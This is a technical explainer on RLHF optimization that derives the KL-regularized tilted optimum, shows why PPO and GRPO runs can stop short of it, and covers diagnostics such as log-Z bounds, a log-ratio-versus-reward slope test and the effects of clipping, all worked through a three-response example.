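# Incomplete optimization under PPO: where trained language-model policies stop short of the KL-regularized optimum

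## The training objective, its exact optimum and how PPO works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that people prefer its answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps. First, developers train a model that can respond to users' questions. Second, they collect human judgments about which answers are better and fit a reward model to those judgments. Third, they sample answers from the language model, rate them with the reward model, and use the ratings to optimize the language model. Many teams have used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this last step. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017) introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games.

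Papers usually describe the last step of training as maximizing reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. This objective has an exact solution that can be written in one line. PPO moves toward that solution through many small updates rather than computing it directly, and engineers may end training well before the policy gets there. Optimization is then incomplete. Trained models often stay close to the starting model, which may be due to the penalty or to incomplete optimization.

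### The objective

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a complete response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution over responses a policy, written π(y|x). Training starts with two identical copies of an existing model, usually one already fine-tuned on example answers with supervised learning. Training updates one copy, while the other stays frozen as the reference model, π_ref.

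The reward model is a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, r(x, y). It is used in place of human judgment because having people rate every sample would be too slow and expensive. Lambert calls the resulting signal a proxy at best.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved:

KL(π‖π_ref) = the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), over responses y that π itself generates.

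The divergence is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. For example, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 to continue book excerpts in a happy tone and steered it to a divergence of 10 nats over 24-token continuations. At 10 nats, the trained model gives its own continuations, on a geometric average, about 22,000 times the probability the reference model gives them.

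With these pieces the KL-regularized objective is

J(π) = E_π[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

averaged over prompts. E_π means the average over responses from the policy, and β is a positive number that sets the price of moving away.

Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the KL penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, which keeps the policy's outputs varied, and it keeps the policy in the range of text where the reward model's scores are still valid. In their style tasks, human labelers judged only the style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without the penalty, the best possible policy gives all its probability to the single response with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this would be undesirable even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

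### The exact optimum and the shortfall

Fix one prompt and drop x from the notation. Writing out the KL term puts everything under one average:

J(π) = −β · E_π[log π(y) − log π_ref(y) − r(y)/β].

The last two terms are the logarithm of π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β), with a minus sign. That product is not a probability distribution, because it does not sum to one over responses, but dividing by its sum makes it one. Call the sum Z and the resulting distribution π*:

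π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Substituting π* into the average gives

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique maximizer, its value is β log Z, and every other policy falls below that value by exactly

J(π*) − J(π) = β · KL(π‖π*).

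This difference is the shortfall. The maximizer π*, the tilted optimum, is the reference distribution reweighted by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, prove the identity in this form, including the average over prompts. *EXACT* (2026) derives the same optimum differently, by setting the derivative of the objective to zero with a Lagrange multiplier that keeps the probabilities summing to one. The algebra also holds when y is more than a single answer, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies it to an agent's whole trajectory.

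The identity contains two KL divergences that are easy to confuse. The penalty in the objective measures distance from the reference model, where training began, while the shortfall measures distance from the tilted optimum, where training would end if it were complete. The size of the shortfall can't be inferred from a small divergence from the reference model alone.

Z is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it exactly for a real language model, and the shortfall is hard to estimate. Comparing policies is easier because β log Z is the same for all of them, so the policy with the higher objective is also closer to π* in this divergence. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) relies on this to justify comparing training methods by the objective's value.

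Reward and β enter the optimum only through their ratio. Doubling every reward has the same effect on π* as halving β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues normalized their rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 on samples from the reference model, then used β = 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used 0.05, or 0.0325 with larger reward models, and found its PPO runs "quite robust" to reward models with very different output ranges. This robustness is a little odd if the runs ended near their tilted optima, which should shift with the scale of the reward unless the code rescales it first. But the remark may refer only to the quality of the final models, and it is weak evidence either way.

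### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, and β is 0.5.

The tilting factors exp(r/β) are 1, 7.39 and 54.60. Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives 0.900, 0.665 and 0.546, which sum to Z = 2.111. Dividing by Z gives the tilted optimum, with probabilities 0.426, 0.315 and 0.259. The objective's value there is 0.5 × log 2.111 = 0.374. The reference model has zero KL penalty and an average reward of 0.11, so the shortfall at the start of training is 0.264.

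| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from reference | Objective | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0 | 0.110 | 0.264 |
| Intermediate policy | 0.739 | 0.201 | 0.061 | 0.322 | 0.124 | 0.260 | 0.114 |
| Tilted optimum | 0.426 | 0.315 | 0.259 | 0.832 | 0.917 | 0.374 | 0 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.000 | 4.605 | −0.303 | 0.676 |

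The last row is the policy that maximizes reward alone. It scores worse on the KL-regularized objective than no training would, because its penalty of 2.303 exceeds its reward of 2. At the optimum, A is still the most likely response even though it has the lowest reward. The reference model makes A ninety times as likely as C, and at this β the rewards are too small to reverse this.

With β = 0.5, the intermediate policy is not fully optimized, and more than 40 percent of the original shortfall remains. The same policy is exactly the tilted optimum for β = 1. Its three probabilities, and its distance of 0.124 nats from the reference model, are the same in both cases. Telling whether it came from an incomplete run with the weaker penalty or a completed run with the stronger one therefore requires knowing the rewards and the β that the engineers set.

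### One iteration of PPO

PPO approaches the optimum by repeatedly sampling responses and adjusting the policy. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, describe the usual setup, which keeps four networks in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a critic. The critic, also called the value model, predicts from an unfinished response the total reward still to come. Zheng and colleagues initialize it from the reward model's weights, as does *Unpacking DPO and PPO*.

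Each iteration begins with the current policy generating a batch of responses. The algorithm stores the policy's probability for each token in them. This version of the policy is the sampling policy, π_old. Zheng and colleagues sampled 128 responses at a time, while Ziegler and colleagues sampled 1,024 for their style tasks and 512 for summarization.

Next comes scoring. The reward model gives each complete response one number, which the algorithm credits to the final token. The KL penalty, by contrast, falls on every token. The probability of a response is a product of token probabilities, so the logarithm of its ratio to the reference probability is a sum, and each token can carry its own share:

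penalty at token t = β · [log π(y_t | x, earlier tokens) − log π_ref(y_t | x, earlier tokens)].

Each token that the policy makes more likely than the reference model does lowers the total reward, and each token that it makes less likely raises it. The total for the whole response is r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), the modified reward that Ziegler and colleagues optimized. The objective J is the average of this modified reward over the policy's own responses.

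The algorithm then estimates advantages. The advantage of a token is how much better things turned out after it than the critic had predicted before it. At each token the basic ingredient is the one-step surprise

δ_t = (reward at t) + V(after t) − V(before t),

where V is the critic's prediction. (Ziegler and colleagues, like this formula, did not discount later rewards.) Generalized advantage estimation, the usual method, adds up the current and later surprises with weights 1, λ, λ² and so on. With λ = 0 the estimate leans entirely on the critic's next prediction and inherits its errors. With λ = 1 it uses the rewards that actually followed and inherits their noise. Practitioners choose something between.

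In the three-response example, treat each response as a single token. At the start the penalties are zero and an accurate critic predicts 0.11, so the advantages are −0.11 for A, 0.89 for B and 1.89 for C. PPO will lower the probability of A and raise the others. At the tilted optimum, the penalized rewards of A, B and C all equal 0.374, because the differences in penalty exactly cancel the differences in reward. Every advantage is then zero, and so is the expected gradient.

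The fourth stage is the update. For each sampled token PPO computes the ratio of its probability under the policy being trained to its probability under the sampling policy. It then takes gradient steps to increase the average of

min( ratio · Â, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â ),

where Â is the estimated advantage and clip(·) holds the ratio inside the stated interval. Schulman and colleagues suggested ε = 0.2. If a token has a positive advantage, raising its probability improves this quantity until the ratio reaches 1.2, after which the token contributes no gradient. For a negative advantage the cut-off is 0.8. So once C has gone from 0.010 to above 0.012, samples of C stop pushing it upward until the next batch. The minimum makes the rule one-sided: if the ratio has moved in the harmful direction, the gradient stays on and can bring it back. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large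 Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as a cheap approximation to a trust region, meaning a limit on how far one update may move the policy.

Clipping has no effect on the first gradient step on each batch, because every ratio is still 1. It matters only because PPO reuses the batch for further steps. Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each batch, called inner epochs, with one gradient step per pass. PPO also trains the critic on the batch, reducing the squared error between its predictions and the observed returns. The algorithm then discards the batch and samples a new one from the updated policy. The style experiments used two million responses in batches of 1,024, which amounts to roughly 2,000 iterations and 8,000 gradient steps.

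In their summary of PPO, Zheng and colleagues write the update as a full maximization of the clipped objective. Schulman and colleagues describe the update as it is run in practice, with a set number of epochs of stochastic gradient ascent. PPO's optimization can therefore be incomplete at two levels. Each batch gets only a few steps toward the best policy for that batch, and training ends after a finite number of iterations.

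### Two anchors, often confused

PPO for language models compares the policy with two earlier versions of itself. Clipping compares it with the sampling policy, which is a few gradient steps old and changes at every iteration. The KL penalty compares it with the reference model, which dates from the start of training and, in the standard setup, never changes.

The reference model helps determine the optimum because it appears in the objective, while the sampling policy appears only in the procedure. Changing the clipping range ε does not move π*, though it may well change how far the policy moves toward it in a given number of iterations. Setting β to zero moves the optimum in the example to "always C", whatever the value of ε. Limiting each update does not limit the total change, since many small updates in one direction can add up to a large one.

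Much of the confusion comes from shared vocabulary. Schulman and colleagues also tested a version of PPO with a "KL penalty" and a coefficient β, but that penalty measured distance from the sampling policy rather than the reference model. Their adaptive variant halved β when an update moved the policy much less than a target distance and doubled it when the update moved the policy much more. Ziegler and colleagues used a similar adaptive β to hold the policy at a chosen total distance from the reference model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* conflates the two controllers when it contrasts its fixed coefficient with the adaptive controller of the original PPO algorithm, which regulated the size of single updates.

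With an adaptive β like Ziegler's, the experimenters choose a target KL divergence and β adjusts to produce it, so the tilted optimum moves during the run. The policy's closeness to the reference model is therefore designed, at least in total distance. With a fixed β, which *Unpacking DPO and PPO* describes as the more common recent practice, the designers set the strength of the KL penalty, and the distance depends on training.

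### The optimum as Bayesian conditioning

Korbak and colleagues interpret the tilted optimum π* as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. This interpretation applies only to a converged policy, because a policy with a positive shortfall is by definition a different distribution from π*. Training may have left such a policy near the prior for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

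Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) build on this reading in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They count reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, like prompting, among the ways to obtain a conditional distribution from a pretrained model, although they are unsure whether that framework is the best one for RLHF. Such conclusions about π* apply to an actual model only to the extent that the model is close to π*.

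Korbak and colleagues treat a bad target and a bad approximation of the target as separate failures. They also note that the network may be unable to represent the posterior, in which case some shortfall would remain even after unlimited training. They concede that their account does not explain why, in RLHF experiments by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model throughout training. The posterior describes only the endpoint of training, so it does not predict how reward changes with KL divergence along the way.

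## How far a trained policy is from the optimum, and how to tell

Papers on RLHF usually report a policy's reward and its KL divergence from the reference model. They rarely report its shortfall, because the sum in Z has far too many terms to compute. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10^94 possible responses of 20 tokens. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* limited responses to two tokens and computed the exact probability that an output from DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2, contains a word from a list of mostly swear words. This took about 50,000 evaluations of the model. Computing Z for the same outputs would also require a reward for each of about 2.5 billion responses.

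Researchers can avoid computing the sum by bounding log Z, comparing objective values between policies, checking a condition that holds only at the optimum, or finding a policy that does better. Of these, only bounding log Z from above and below shows how large the shortfall is.

### Bounding log Z from both sides

The bounds use importance weights. Take any distribution q over responses that is easy to sample from, draw a response y, and compute

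w(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / q(y).

The average of log w is log Z − KL(q‖π*) when y comes from q and log Z + KL(π*‖q) when y comes from the tilted optimum π*, so the two averages bracket log Z. In the three-response example, log Z is 0.747. The averages are 0.22 and 1.66 with the reference model as q. With the intermediate policy as q, they are 0.52 and 1.03, which are closer together because that policy is closer to the optimum. Averaging the weights of many responses before taking the logarithm narrows the bracket further, and the bounds converge as the number of responses grows.

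Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, developed such bounds for language models and used them to measure PPO. Sequential Monte Carlo builds many responses in parallel, one token at a time. After each token it duplicates the promising partial responses and drops the poor ones. It ranks them with learned "twist functions", which estimate from a partial response how large the tilting factor exp(r/β) will be once the response is complete. They can also steer the choice of each token. With this steering, plain importance weighting gave bounds as tight as full sequential Monte Carlo, so Zhao and colleagues used the simpler method to measure PPO, with 500 responses per estimate.

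The upper bound needs at least one exact sample from π*, which is usually very hard to get. Zhao and colleagues chose tasks that made it possible. In two of them, the reward was the logarithm of the probability that a classifier gave to a label, such as "toxic", and β was 1, so the tilting factor is that probability. Sampling from the reference model and keeping each response with that probability yields exact samples from π*, though collecting 2,000 toxic stories this way took several hours. In the third task, the policy had to fill in the text before a given ending, and the reward was the log-probability of the ending under the reference model. An exact sample is very easy to get in this task, by generating a longer text from the reference model and treating its last tokens as the given ending.

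The experiments used two small models. The toxicity and infilling tasks used TinyStories-33M, a 33-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, and the task of generating one-star product reviews used GPT-2 Medium. PPO took four gradient steps on each batch of 100 responses. Training ran for 2,048 batches on the toxicity and review tasks and 5,500 on the main infilling task. The researchers searched coarsely over learning rates but did not tune the number of gradient steps per batch.

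| Task | PPO, KL(π‖π*) | PPO, KL(π*‖π) | Lowest KL(π‖π*) of six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic stories, 20 tokens | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 1.32 ± 0.04 | 0.98 (PPO) |
| One-star reviews, 10 tokens | 1.04 ± 0.31 | 0.87 ± 0.20 | 0.55 (contrastive twist learning) |
| Infilling, 15 tokens | 19.37 ± 0.41 | 14.07 ± 0.50 | 13.27 (distributional policy gradient) |
| Infilling, 2 tokens | 0.52 ± 0.04 | 1.09 ± 0.34 | 0.16 (distributional policy gradient) |

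The shortfall is β times KL(π‖π*). Because β is 1, the numbers in that column equal the shortfall in units of reward. KL(π*‖π) averages over the optimum's responses rather than the policy's, so it is large when the policy rarely produces responses that the optimum produces often.

A shortfall of 0.98 means that the policy gives its own stories, on a geometric average, about 2.7 times the probability that the optimum gives them. That gap is modest, and no other method did better on this task. On the reviews, contrastive twist learning, which the same researchers introduced, got about twice as close to the optimum as PPO did. PPO ended much farther from the optimum on the main infilling task, but that task was also much harder, since one network had to handle thousands of different endings. Distributional policy gradient also had an advantage there because it trained on exact samples from the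 target, which PPO cannot use.

Perhaps the most surprising result is that PPO ended with three times the shortfall of the best method even when it had only two tokens to generate. Errors in the estimate of log Z would shift every method's score by the same amount, so they cannot explain the difference.

Exact samples become scarce as β falls. At β = 0.05, a response that scores 2 points below the highest possible reward would pass the filter with probability e^−40. Zhao and colleagues had no exact samples for targets with a stronger tilt than β = 1, so they could not bound log Z from above for those targets. A lower bound alone gives a minimum for the shortfall, but it cannot show that the shortfall is small.

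Almost no direct measurements of this shortfall exist for large production models. The models in these experiments had at most a few hundred million parameters and wrote at most 20 tokens, whereas commercial assistants are far larger and often write thousands. Outsiders cannot measure the shortfall without the reward model, the reference model and β, which companies seldom publish. Claims about how close production models come to their tilted optima are therefore mostly extrapolated from small experiments or inferred from how the training works.

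### Returns and the straight-line test

Some tests take less compute because they use numbers that a PPO run already produces. The average return in a training log, meaning the reward minus the KL penalty, estimates J(π), so when the return rises by 0.1, the shortfall falls by 0.1. Calculating how much of the shortfall remains requires log Z. Without it, a flat curve may mean that the policy has reached the optimum or that it has stalled before getting there. Comparisons between runs require the same reward, β, reference model and prompts, because changing any of these changes the maximum of J(π).

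The KL part of the return is noisy. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that the usual estimate, the average log ratio over sampled responses, has high variance and can be negative, although the true divergence never is. In the three-response example, the log ratios at the optimum are −0.75 for A, 1.25 for B and 3.25 for C, and their probability-weighted average, the true divergence, is 0.92. About 3 percent of four-response batches contain only A's and give an estimate of −0.75. Amini and colleagues instead compute the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position in a sampled response. This estimate is correct on average, never has more variance than the usual one and needs no additional computation.

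The same log ratios provide a stricter test. Taking the logarithm of the formula for the tilted optimum gives

log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) = r(y)/β − log Z.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged this equation to express reward in terms of the policy, and built a training method on it. The equation also works as a diagnostic. At the optimum, plotting log ratio against reward for many responses to one prompt gives a straight line with slope 1/β.

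The table applies this to the three-response example, where β is 0.5 and the slope should be 2. It adds a "lopsided" policy, with probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, that has learned to prefer B but has not discovered C.

| Policy | Log ratio, A | Log ratio, B | Log ratio, C | Slope | Average reward | KL from reference | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.110 | 0 | 0.264 |
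| Lopsided policy | −0.25 | 1.17 | 0 | no line | 0.310 | 0.163 | 0.145 |
| Intermediate policy | −0.20 | 0.80 | 1.80 | 1 | 0.322 | 0.124 | 0.114 |
| Tilted optimum | −0.75 | 1.25 | 3.25 | 2 | 0.832 | 0.917 | 0 |

The intermediate policy's points fall on a line with a slope of 1, which is too shallow. This slope corresponds to an effective β of 1, twice the value the engineers set. The lopsided policy has no effective β because its points do not fall on a line. The two policies have similar shortfalls, but the plot shows that the intermediate policy has moved in the right proportions and not far enough, while the lopsided policy has missed the best response.

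Each point on such a plot is exact, since the models give the log-probabilities and the reward model gives the score. But a policy's own samples may span only a narrow range of rewards, and a good fit among 50 samples is no evidence about responses that never appeared. The expected slope will also be wrong unless the plot uses the same reward that PPO optimized, including any rescaling and extra penalties in the code.

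### Finding a better policy

A policy cannot be optimal for any β if another policy earns more reward at the same or a smaller KL divergence from the reference model. The lopsided policy fails this test because the intermediate policy earns more reward at a smaller divergence.

The intermediate policy passes despite its shortfall because an exact optimum for any β earns the highest reward possible at its own KL divergence. A plot of reward against KL can therefore prove that a policy is suboptimal, but a policy that stopped too early may look optimal on it. Detecting that kind of gap requires using β, through either the return or the slope.

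The best-known comparison of this type comes from Rafailov and colleagues. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on IMDb movie reviews and then trained it to continue reviews positively, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Across 22 runs of several methods, they varied how strongly the policy was kept close to the reference model, using target KL divergences of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats for PPO. Every 100 steps, they measured the true reward and the KL divergence from the reference model.

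DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every level of KL, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. Errors in a learned reward model therefore cannot explain the difference, and neither can a lack of capacity, since both methods trained the same network. Something in their training must have kept those PPO policies from reaching the optimum.

This result is now mostly of historical interest because it concerns one sentiment task, a small model and the PPO implementations of 2023. The researchers who proposed DPO also tuned the PPO baseline, although they improved on an off-the-shelf version by normalizing rewards and adjusting its settings. The experiment shows that PPO can stop short of the optimum, but not how often or by how much.

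The more recent *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO with a new algorithm, KLQ, which builds a token-level version of the straight-line condition into the model. KLQ writes the predicted value of each token as β·log(π/π_ref) plus a learned baseline, then adjusts the policy so that these predictions match the returns that follow. The researchers trained Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on summarization and single-turn dialogue, with 75,000 sampled responses per run. When they varied β and plotted final reward against KL, the two algorithms gave similar results, and the researchers attributed most of the remaining differences to noise.

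GPT-4o mini, used as a judge, preferred KLQ's responses, but it compared the models on only 32 prompts per task at each β, and the objective does not include a judge's preference.

The tie between KLQ and PPO is weak evidence that PPO was near the optimum, because both algorithms could have stopped short of it. They had the same budget and learned only from their own samples. They are also not very independent, since Brown and colleagues prove that, in an idealized form, KLQ's updates match those of a modified PPO with two KL penalties. KLQ ran with settings that others had tuned for PPO, and it might have outperformed PPO with settings tuned for KLQ. The researchers call their experiments preliminary.

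### Three explanations for a gap

A positive shortfall can remain after optimization has finished, because the network may be unable to represent the optimum or the gradient may lead to a different target.

**The network cannot represent the optimum.** Zhao and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained only a new final linear layer on top of a frozen model and it ended farther from the target than versions with more trainable layers. One can rule this explanation out by finding a policy with the same trainable parts that gets closer. On the one-star review task, PPO and contrastive twist learning trained the same architecture from the same starting values, and PPO ended 1.04 nats from the target while contrastive twist learning ended 0.55 nats away. Limited capacity therefore cannot account for roughly half of PPO's gap, though the uncertainty on PPO's figure is wide. The remaining 0.55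 nats could have any of the three causes.

**The gradient leads to a different target.** The KL term averages over responses sampled from the policy, so a correct gradient has to account for how the distribution of those responses changes with the policy. PPO does this by including the log ratio in the reward and treating it as a constant. Other implementations add an estimate of the KL divergence to the loss and differentiate it directly.

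*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) analyzes two common estimates of the KL divergence, each placed either in the reward or in the loss. When the responses come from the current policy, only one of these four combinations, the log ratio in the reward, gives the correct gradient. With the log ratio in the loss, the penalty's gradient is ∇log π, which averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without keeping the policy close to the reference, whatever the value of β.

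Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular variant of PPO that replaces the critic with comparisons among several responses to the same prompt, puts a different estimate in the loss:

π_ref/π − 1 − log(π_ref/π), computed for each token.

This estimate has the right average, but its gradient at each token is that of KL(π_ref‖π), the KL divergence in the opposite direction. In the three-response example with β = 0.5, a fully converged run using this gradient would give A, B and C probabilities of 0.224, 0.045 and 0.731, instead of 0.426, 0.315 and 0.259. The policy would move too far, ending 2.79 nats from the reference model rather than 0.917, and its value on the intended objective would be 0.109, about the same as with no training.

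The straight-line test can detect this error. At GRPO's endpoint in the example, log(π/π_ref) is not linear in reward, but π_ref/π falls linearly with reward. If the code is available, reading it is even easier.

Shah and colleagues tested whether the placement matters in practice by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 math problems. Training collapsed when they put the second estimate in the reward. It was stable with that estimate in the loss, as in GRPO, but the correct version did better. At β = 0.05, the correct version improved Qwen's accuracy by a relative average of 6 percent on math tests and 19 percent on science tests outside the training domain. For Llama, the improvements were 16 and 4 percent. These are differences in accuracy rather than in the objective, so they show that the choice matters but don't measure the shortfall from the optimum.

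Reusing a batch causes a further error. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* that GRPO samples its responses from π_old but averages the KL estimate as if they came from π. Without a weight of π/π_old on each term, the gradient is not that of the intended objective. In standard PPO, according to Shah and colleagues, even the log ratio in the reward is no longer exact once the policy has moved away from π_old, because the algorithm reweights single tokens rather than whole responses.

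**Optimization is unfinished.** The direct test is to continue training with the same code and objective. If the return keeps rising, the earlier policy had not converged. The learning rate must be high enough for the policy to keep improving, since many training schedules reduce it toward zero, which flattens the return curve whether or not the policy has converged. If training is unfinished, the slope on a plot of log ratio against reward may still be rising toward 1/β. If the return stays flat and the points still do not fit a line with slope 1/β, the cause could be a limit of the network, a wrong gradient, or a gradient too weak or noisy to make progress.

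Noise in the gradient estimate can be enough to keep a trained policy short of the optimum. Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive movie reviews, using either the usual estimate of the KL gradient or their less noisy one. Both estimates are correct on average, so the runs had the same optimum, and they used the same network. The models trained with the less noisy gradient varied less from run to run and were more often among those with the highest reward for their KL divergence.

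## What clipping does to the size of each update

Clipping is designed to discard part of the gradient, so it is an obvious possible cause when a PPO run stops short of the tilted optimum. The amount discarded depends mostly on how many gradient steps PPO takes on each batch and how old the batch is.

### The clipped objective, case by case

For one sampled token, the gradient of PPO's clipped objective is

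m · ratio · Â · ∇log π(token).

As before, the ratio compares the policy with the sampling policy, and Â is the estimated advantage. The factor m is either 1 or 0. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls it a mask. With the usual ε of 0.2, m works as follows.

| Ratio | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Gradient on, raises the token | Gradient off |
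| 0.8 to 1.2 | Gradient on, raises the token | Gradient on, lowers the token |
| Above 1.2 | Gradient off | Gradient on, lowers the token |

Response C in the three-response example starts with an advantage of 1.89. PPO multiplies the advantage by the ratio and by the clipped ratio, and keeps the smaller product. At a ratio of 1.1, both products are 2.08. At 1.5, they are 2.84 and 2.27, so PPO keeps 2.27. It keeps that same value for every ratio above 1.2, so the gradient there is zero. For a token with an advantage of −1, the value is −0.8 for every ratio below 0.8, so the gradient is again zero. If that token has instead become 1.5 times as likely, the products are −1.5 and −1.2. PPO keeps −1.5, so the gradient is not zero and further steps can lower the token's probability again.

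Every ratio is 1 on the first gradient step of a batch, so if training takes only one step per batch, removing the clipping rule doesn't change the run.

The rule also does not limit the size of any single step, because PPO computes the mask before it takes the step. Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, show how a step can overshoot the limit as a result. Suppose a large first step takes C from 0.010 to 0.030. Its ratio is now 3, so samples of C contribute no gradient for the rest of the batch, and nothing pushes C back toward 0.012. PPO then draws a new batch from the updated policy, and the next limit is 0.036. Hsu and colleagues explain that with a KL penalty measured from the sampling policy, overshooting would instead produce a large gradient in the opposite direction, which would move the policy back before the next batch.

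C can keep rising after clipping has set its own gradient to zero, because all tokens share the same network weights and updates for other tokens also change C.

The 20 percent limit applies to single tokens, and the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. If each of 100 tokens becomes 1.2 times as likely, every token is still inside the range, but the whole response becomes about 83 million times as likely. PPO also checks only the tokens it sampled, not the rest of the distribution. So even if no step overshoots, it is wrong to say that each update changes the policy by at most 20 percent, a common summary that also appears in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

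### How fast a policy can move under clipping

Suppose PPO multiplies a token's probability by 1.2, the clipping limit, on every batch. A token that starts at 1 percent then needs about 21 batches to reach 50 percent, since log 50 / log 1.2 ≈ 21.5, and one that starts at 0.001 percent needs about 59.

In the three-response example, C's probability has to rise from 0.010 to 0.259 to reach the tilted optimum, which takes 18 batches at the limit. A and B need fewer. The style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues ran for about 2,000 batches, so a limit like this would have left them plenty of time. A real run takes longer than 18 batches because the advantages shrink as the policy approaches the optimum. Clipping doesn't cause that extra delay, since small advantages tend to produce small steps that stay within the clipping range.

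This arithmetic assumes that the same choice comes up in every batch. Most prompts come up only a few times in a run, so the policy's behavior on any one of them changes mainly through updates on other prompts. Clipping does not directly restrict these indirect changes, so a token's probability can grow by more than a factor of 1.2 per batch. But the probability of a token that PPO rarely samples may grow much more slowly than that.

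Clipping does not keep the policy near the reference model, because the limit for each batch is measured from the policy at the start of that batch. With β set to zero, the same limit of 1.2 would let the probability of C rise from 0.010 to 0.95 in 25 batches.

An experiment in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this. The paper's training method has two KL penalties, one toward the reference model and one toward the sampling policy. When the researchers removed only the penalty toward the reference model, responses became unnecessarily long, and 8 percent lacked an end-of-text marker. The method limits updates with a penalty instead of PPO's clipping rule, but both measure updates from the sampling policy, which changes during training.

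### How often clipping acts in RLHF

Clipping could still leave the policy short of the optimum, either by slowing a run that ends before it converges or by distorting the updates so that the run converges to a different policy. Both effects should depend on how much of the gradient clipping removes.

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) found that clipping affected less than 5 percent of the loss per batch on average in RLHF runs with Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B on summarization and dialogue. This held for every combination of model and dataset. Turning clipping off did no harm and, if anything, raised the reward slightly. They concluded that the policy changes slowly from one iteration to the next, so PPO's protection against large updates is rarely necessary in this setting.

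The figure is low partly because they used a learning rate of one millionth and took only two gradient steps per batch. Clipping cannot act on the first step, so an average below 5 percent over both steps could mean almost 10 percent on the second.

Another reason is that language models often assign nearly all the probability to one token. A token whose probability is already above about 0.83 can never reach the upper limit, because 1.2 times its probability would exceed 1. In the fine-tuned Llama model that Ahmadian and colleagues examined, the most probable token had a probability of about 0.6 at each position after the first.

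The slight gain from removing clipping is harder to interpret because the researchers also turned off a separate clipping rule for the critic, so the gain may have nothing to do with the policy's clipping. Their larger comparison is even weaker evidence about policy clipping. On dialogue with Llama, plain policy gradient training, which has no clipping, won 52.3 percent of comparisons against the dataset's preferred responses, while PPO won 32.0 percent. But the two methods also estimate advantages differently, and the same paper shows that this choice clearly affects reward. The PPO model's responses in that experiment averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 39.1 for plain policy gradient, which suggests that something else had gone wrong.

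These results all concern reward or win rates rather than the KL-regularized objective. Still, clipping affects so little of the loss that it seems unlikely to explain a large shortfall, unless the tokens it affects are unusually important.

### Which tokens clipping affects

Qi and colleagues argue that PPO's clipping constrains rare tokens more tightly than common ones because the probability ratio measures relative change. If a token's probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, the ratio is 100, far outside the clipping range, although hardly any probability has moved. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, almost a fifth of the total probability has moved to other tokens, but the ratio is 0.808 and clipping does not apply.

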